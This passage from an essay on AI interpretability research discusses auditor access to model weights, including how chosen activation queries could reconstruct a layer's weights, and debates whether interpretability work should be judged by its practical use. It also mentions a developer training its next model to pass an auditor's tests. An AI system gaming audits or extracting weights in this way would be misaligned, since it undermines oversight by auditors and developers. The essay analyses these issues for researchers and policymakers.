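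Written reasoning is ordinary text, so a rival could easily collect it and train a model to reproduce the steps as well as the answers. In the distillation experiments described earlier, even quirks passed from one model to another through the first model's outputs. Showing only a summary gives a rival less to copy, but an inspector who reads only the summary may miss an important sentence in the full reasoning.

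Developers can let an auditor experiment on a model without handing over its weights. Under Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" arrangement, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but an auditor with enough freedom could still reconstruct them. Suppose she can choose the activation k that enters one layer and read the result, Wk, where W is the layer's table of weights. If W has two columns, entering (1, 0) returns the first and entering (0, 1) returns the second. For a layer with 4,096 columns, 4,096 such requests reveal the whole table. The steps between layers make this harder in practice, but a cautious developer will want to limit what the auditor can request, and the limits may rule out experiments she needs.

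The auditor could instead work on the developer's premises, under supervision, much as the outside researchers did when they studied the break-in at Hugging Face. But the developer then controls how long she stays and what she sees, and other researchers can't repeat her analysis unless the developer invites them too. Supervision also lets the developer see the auditor's tests and train its next model to pass them, so she would need new tests for each visit.

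A legal right of access, such as the European Commission's, overrides a refusal but doesn't remove the risk of leaks, so an arrangement of this kind is still necessary.

### What the research is for

Even researchers with access disagree about whether they should try to improve systems at all. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its work by what it enables people to do. They call research actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability, and they rate it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. Research presented with the claim that its results "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

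Some researchers blame the shortage of actionable interpretability research partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who objected that the work wasn't actionable enough.

The most demanding part of their proposal concerns what interpretability methods are compared with. Researchers often compare one method only with another, but a developer also needs to know whether the method works better than rewriting the prompt or training the model a little further. In AxBench, a set of tests for steering language models, these simpler approaches often did better. Such results give developers little reason to look inside the model. The case for the penalty that reduced sycophancy in OLMo is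 stronger because the researchers compared the penalty with several alternatives.

David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, defended curiosity-driven research in a December 2025 essay. He argued, in Orgad and colleagues' summary, that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Their own examples support him. In 2021, researchers proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that looks up stored values. They recommended no specific use for this idea, so their paper would have scored poorly on a strict test of usefulness, but others later used the idea to build methods for editing facts.

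However, people remember those examples because they succeeded. Measuring how often exploratory work succeeds would require counting the failures too. One citation study found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to a model's training, architecture or evaluation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that many researchers assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

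The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary and ask only that the field keep track of what it makes possible. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, a researcher who understands part of a network can already use that knowledge, even if only to predict what the model will do next.

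Moshkovitz and colleagues see the problem starting earlier, when explanation methods are developed. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a study with users. They want the field to give higher priority to clear definitions and to tests of whether explanations are useful, though they don't ask researchers to stop inventing methods. Deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a good theory of it, but they argue that it had benchmark scores to show it was improving, whereas work on explanations has no comparably clear signal. Their criticism applies to methods that promise to help people, not to research that mainly seeks scientific understanding.

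Shoemaker (2025), in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, objects to the focus on usefulness that the other papers share, though he wrote the essay in March 2024 and wasn't replying to them. He argues that interpretability researchers treat interpretation as a way to correct failures and hardly consider what else it could be for. He wants literary scholars to join red teams, the groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and ask other questions. But he fears that their findings would also end up serving "the system patch and company profit", since anything they publish about a model's odd behaviour can help its developer train the next one.

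Two researchers found some strange strings in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models, many of them usernames or scraps of computer logs. When asked to repeat one, a model might insult the user or return a different word. The leading explanation was that the strings were in the vocabulary but missing from the training data, so the model had never learned what to do with them. The discussion then moved on to whether the distance between the lists of numbers that represent two words measures how close the words are in meaning. A company can fix the fault by removing the strings, and it has no commercial need to answer the larger question.

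Shoemaker is right that a company profits from free criticism of its product, but its users may benefit too. After Gender Shades, face classifiers made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. The repair also made the classifiers easier to sell, and it did not settle whether the police should use face recognition at all. Orgad and colleagues answer part of his objection by asking researchers to say who can act on a finding, including users and policymakers as well as developers. A policymaker might use a finding to restrict a product that its developer would rather patch.
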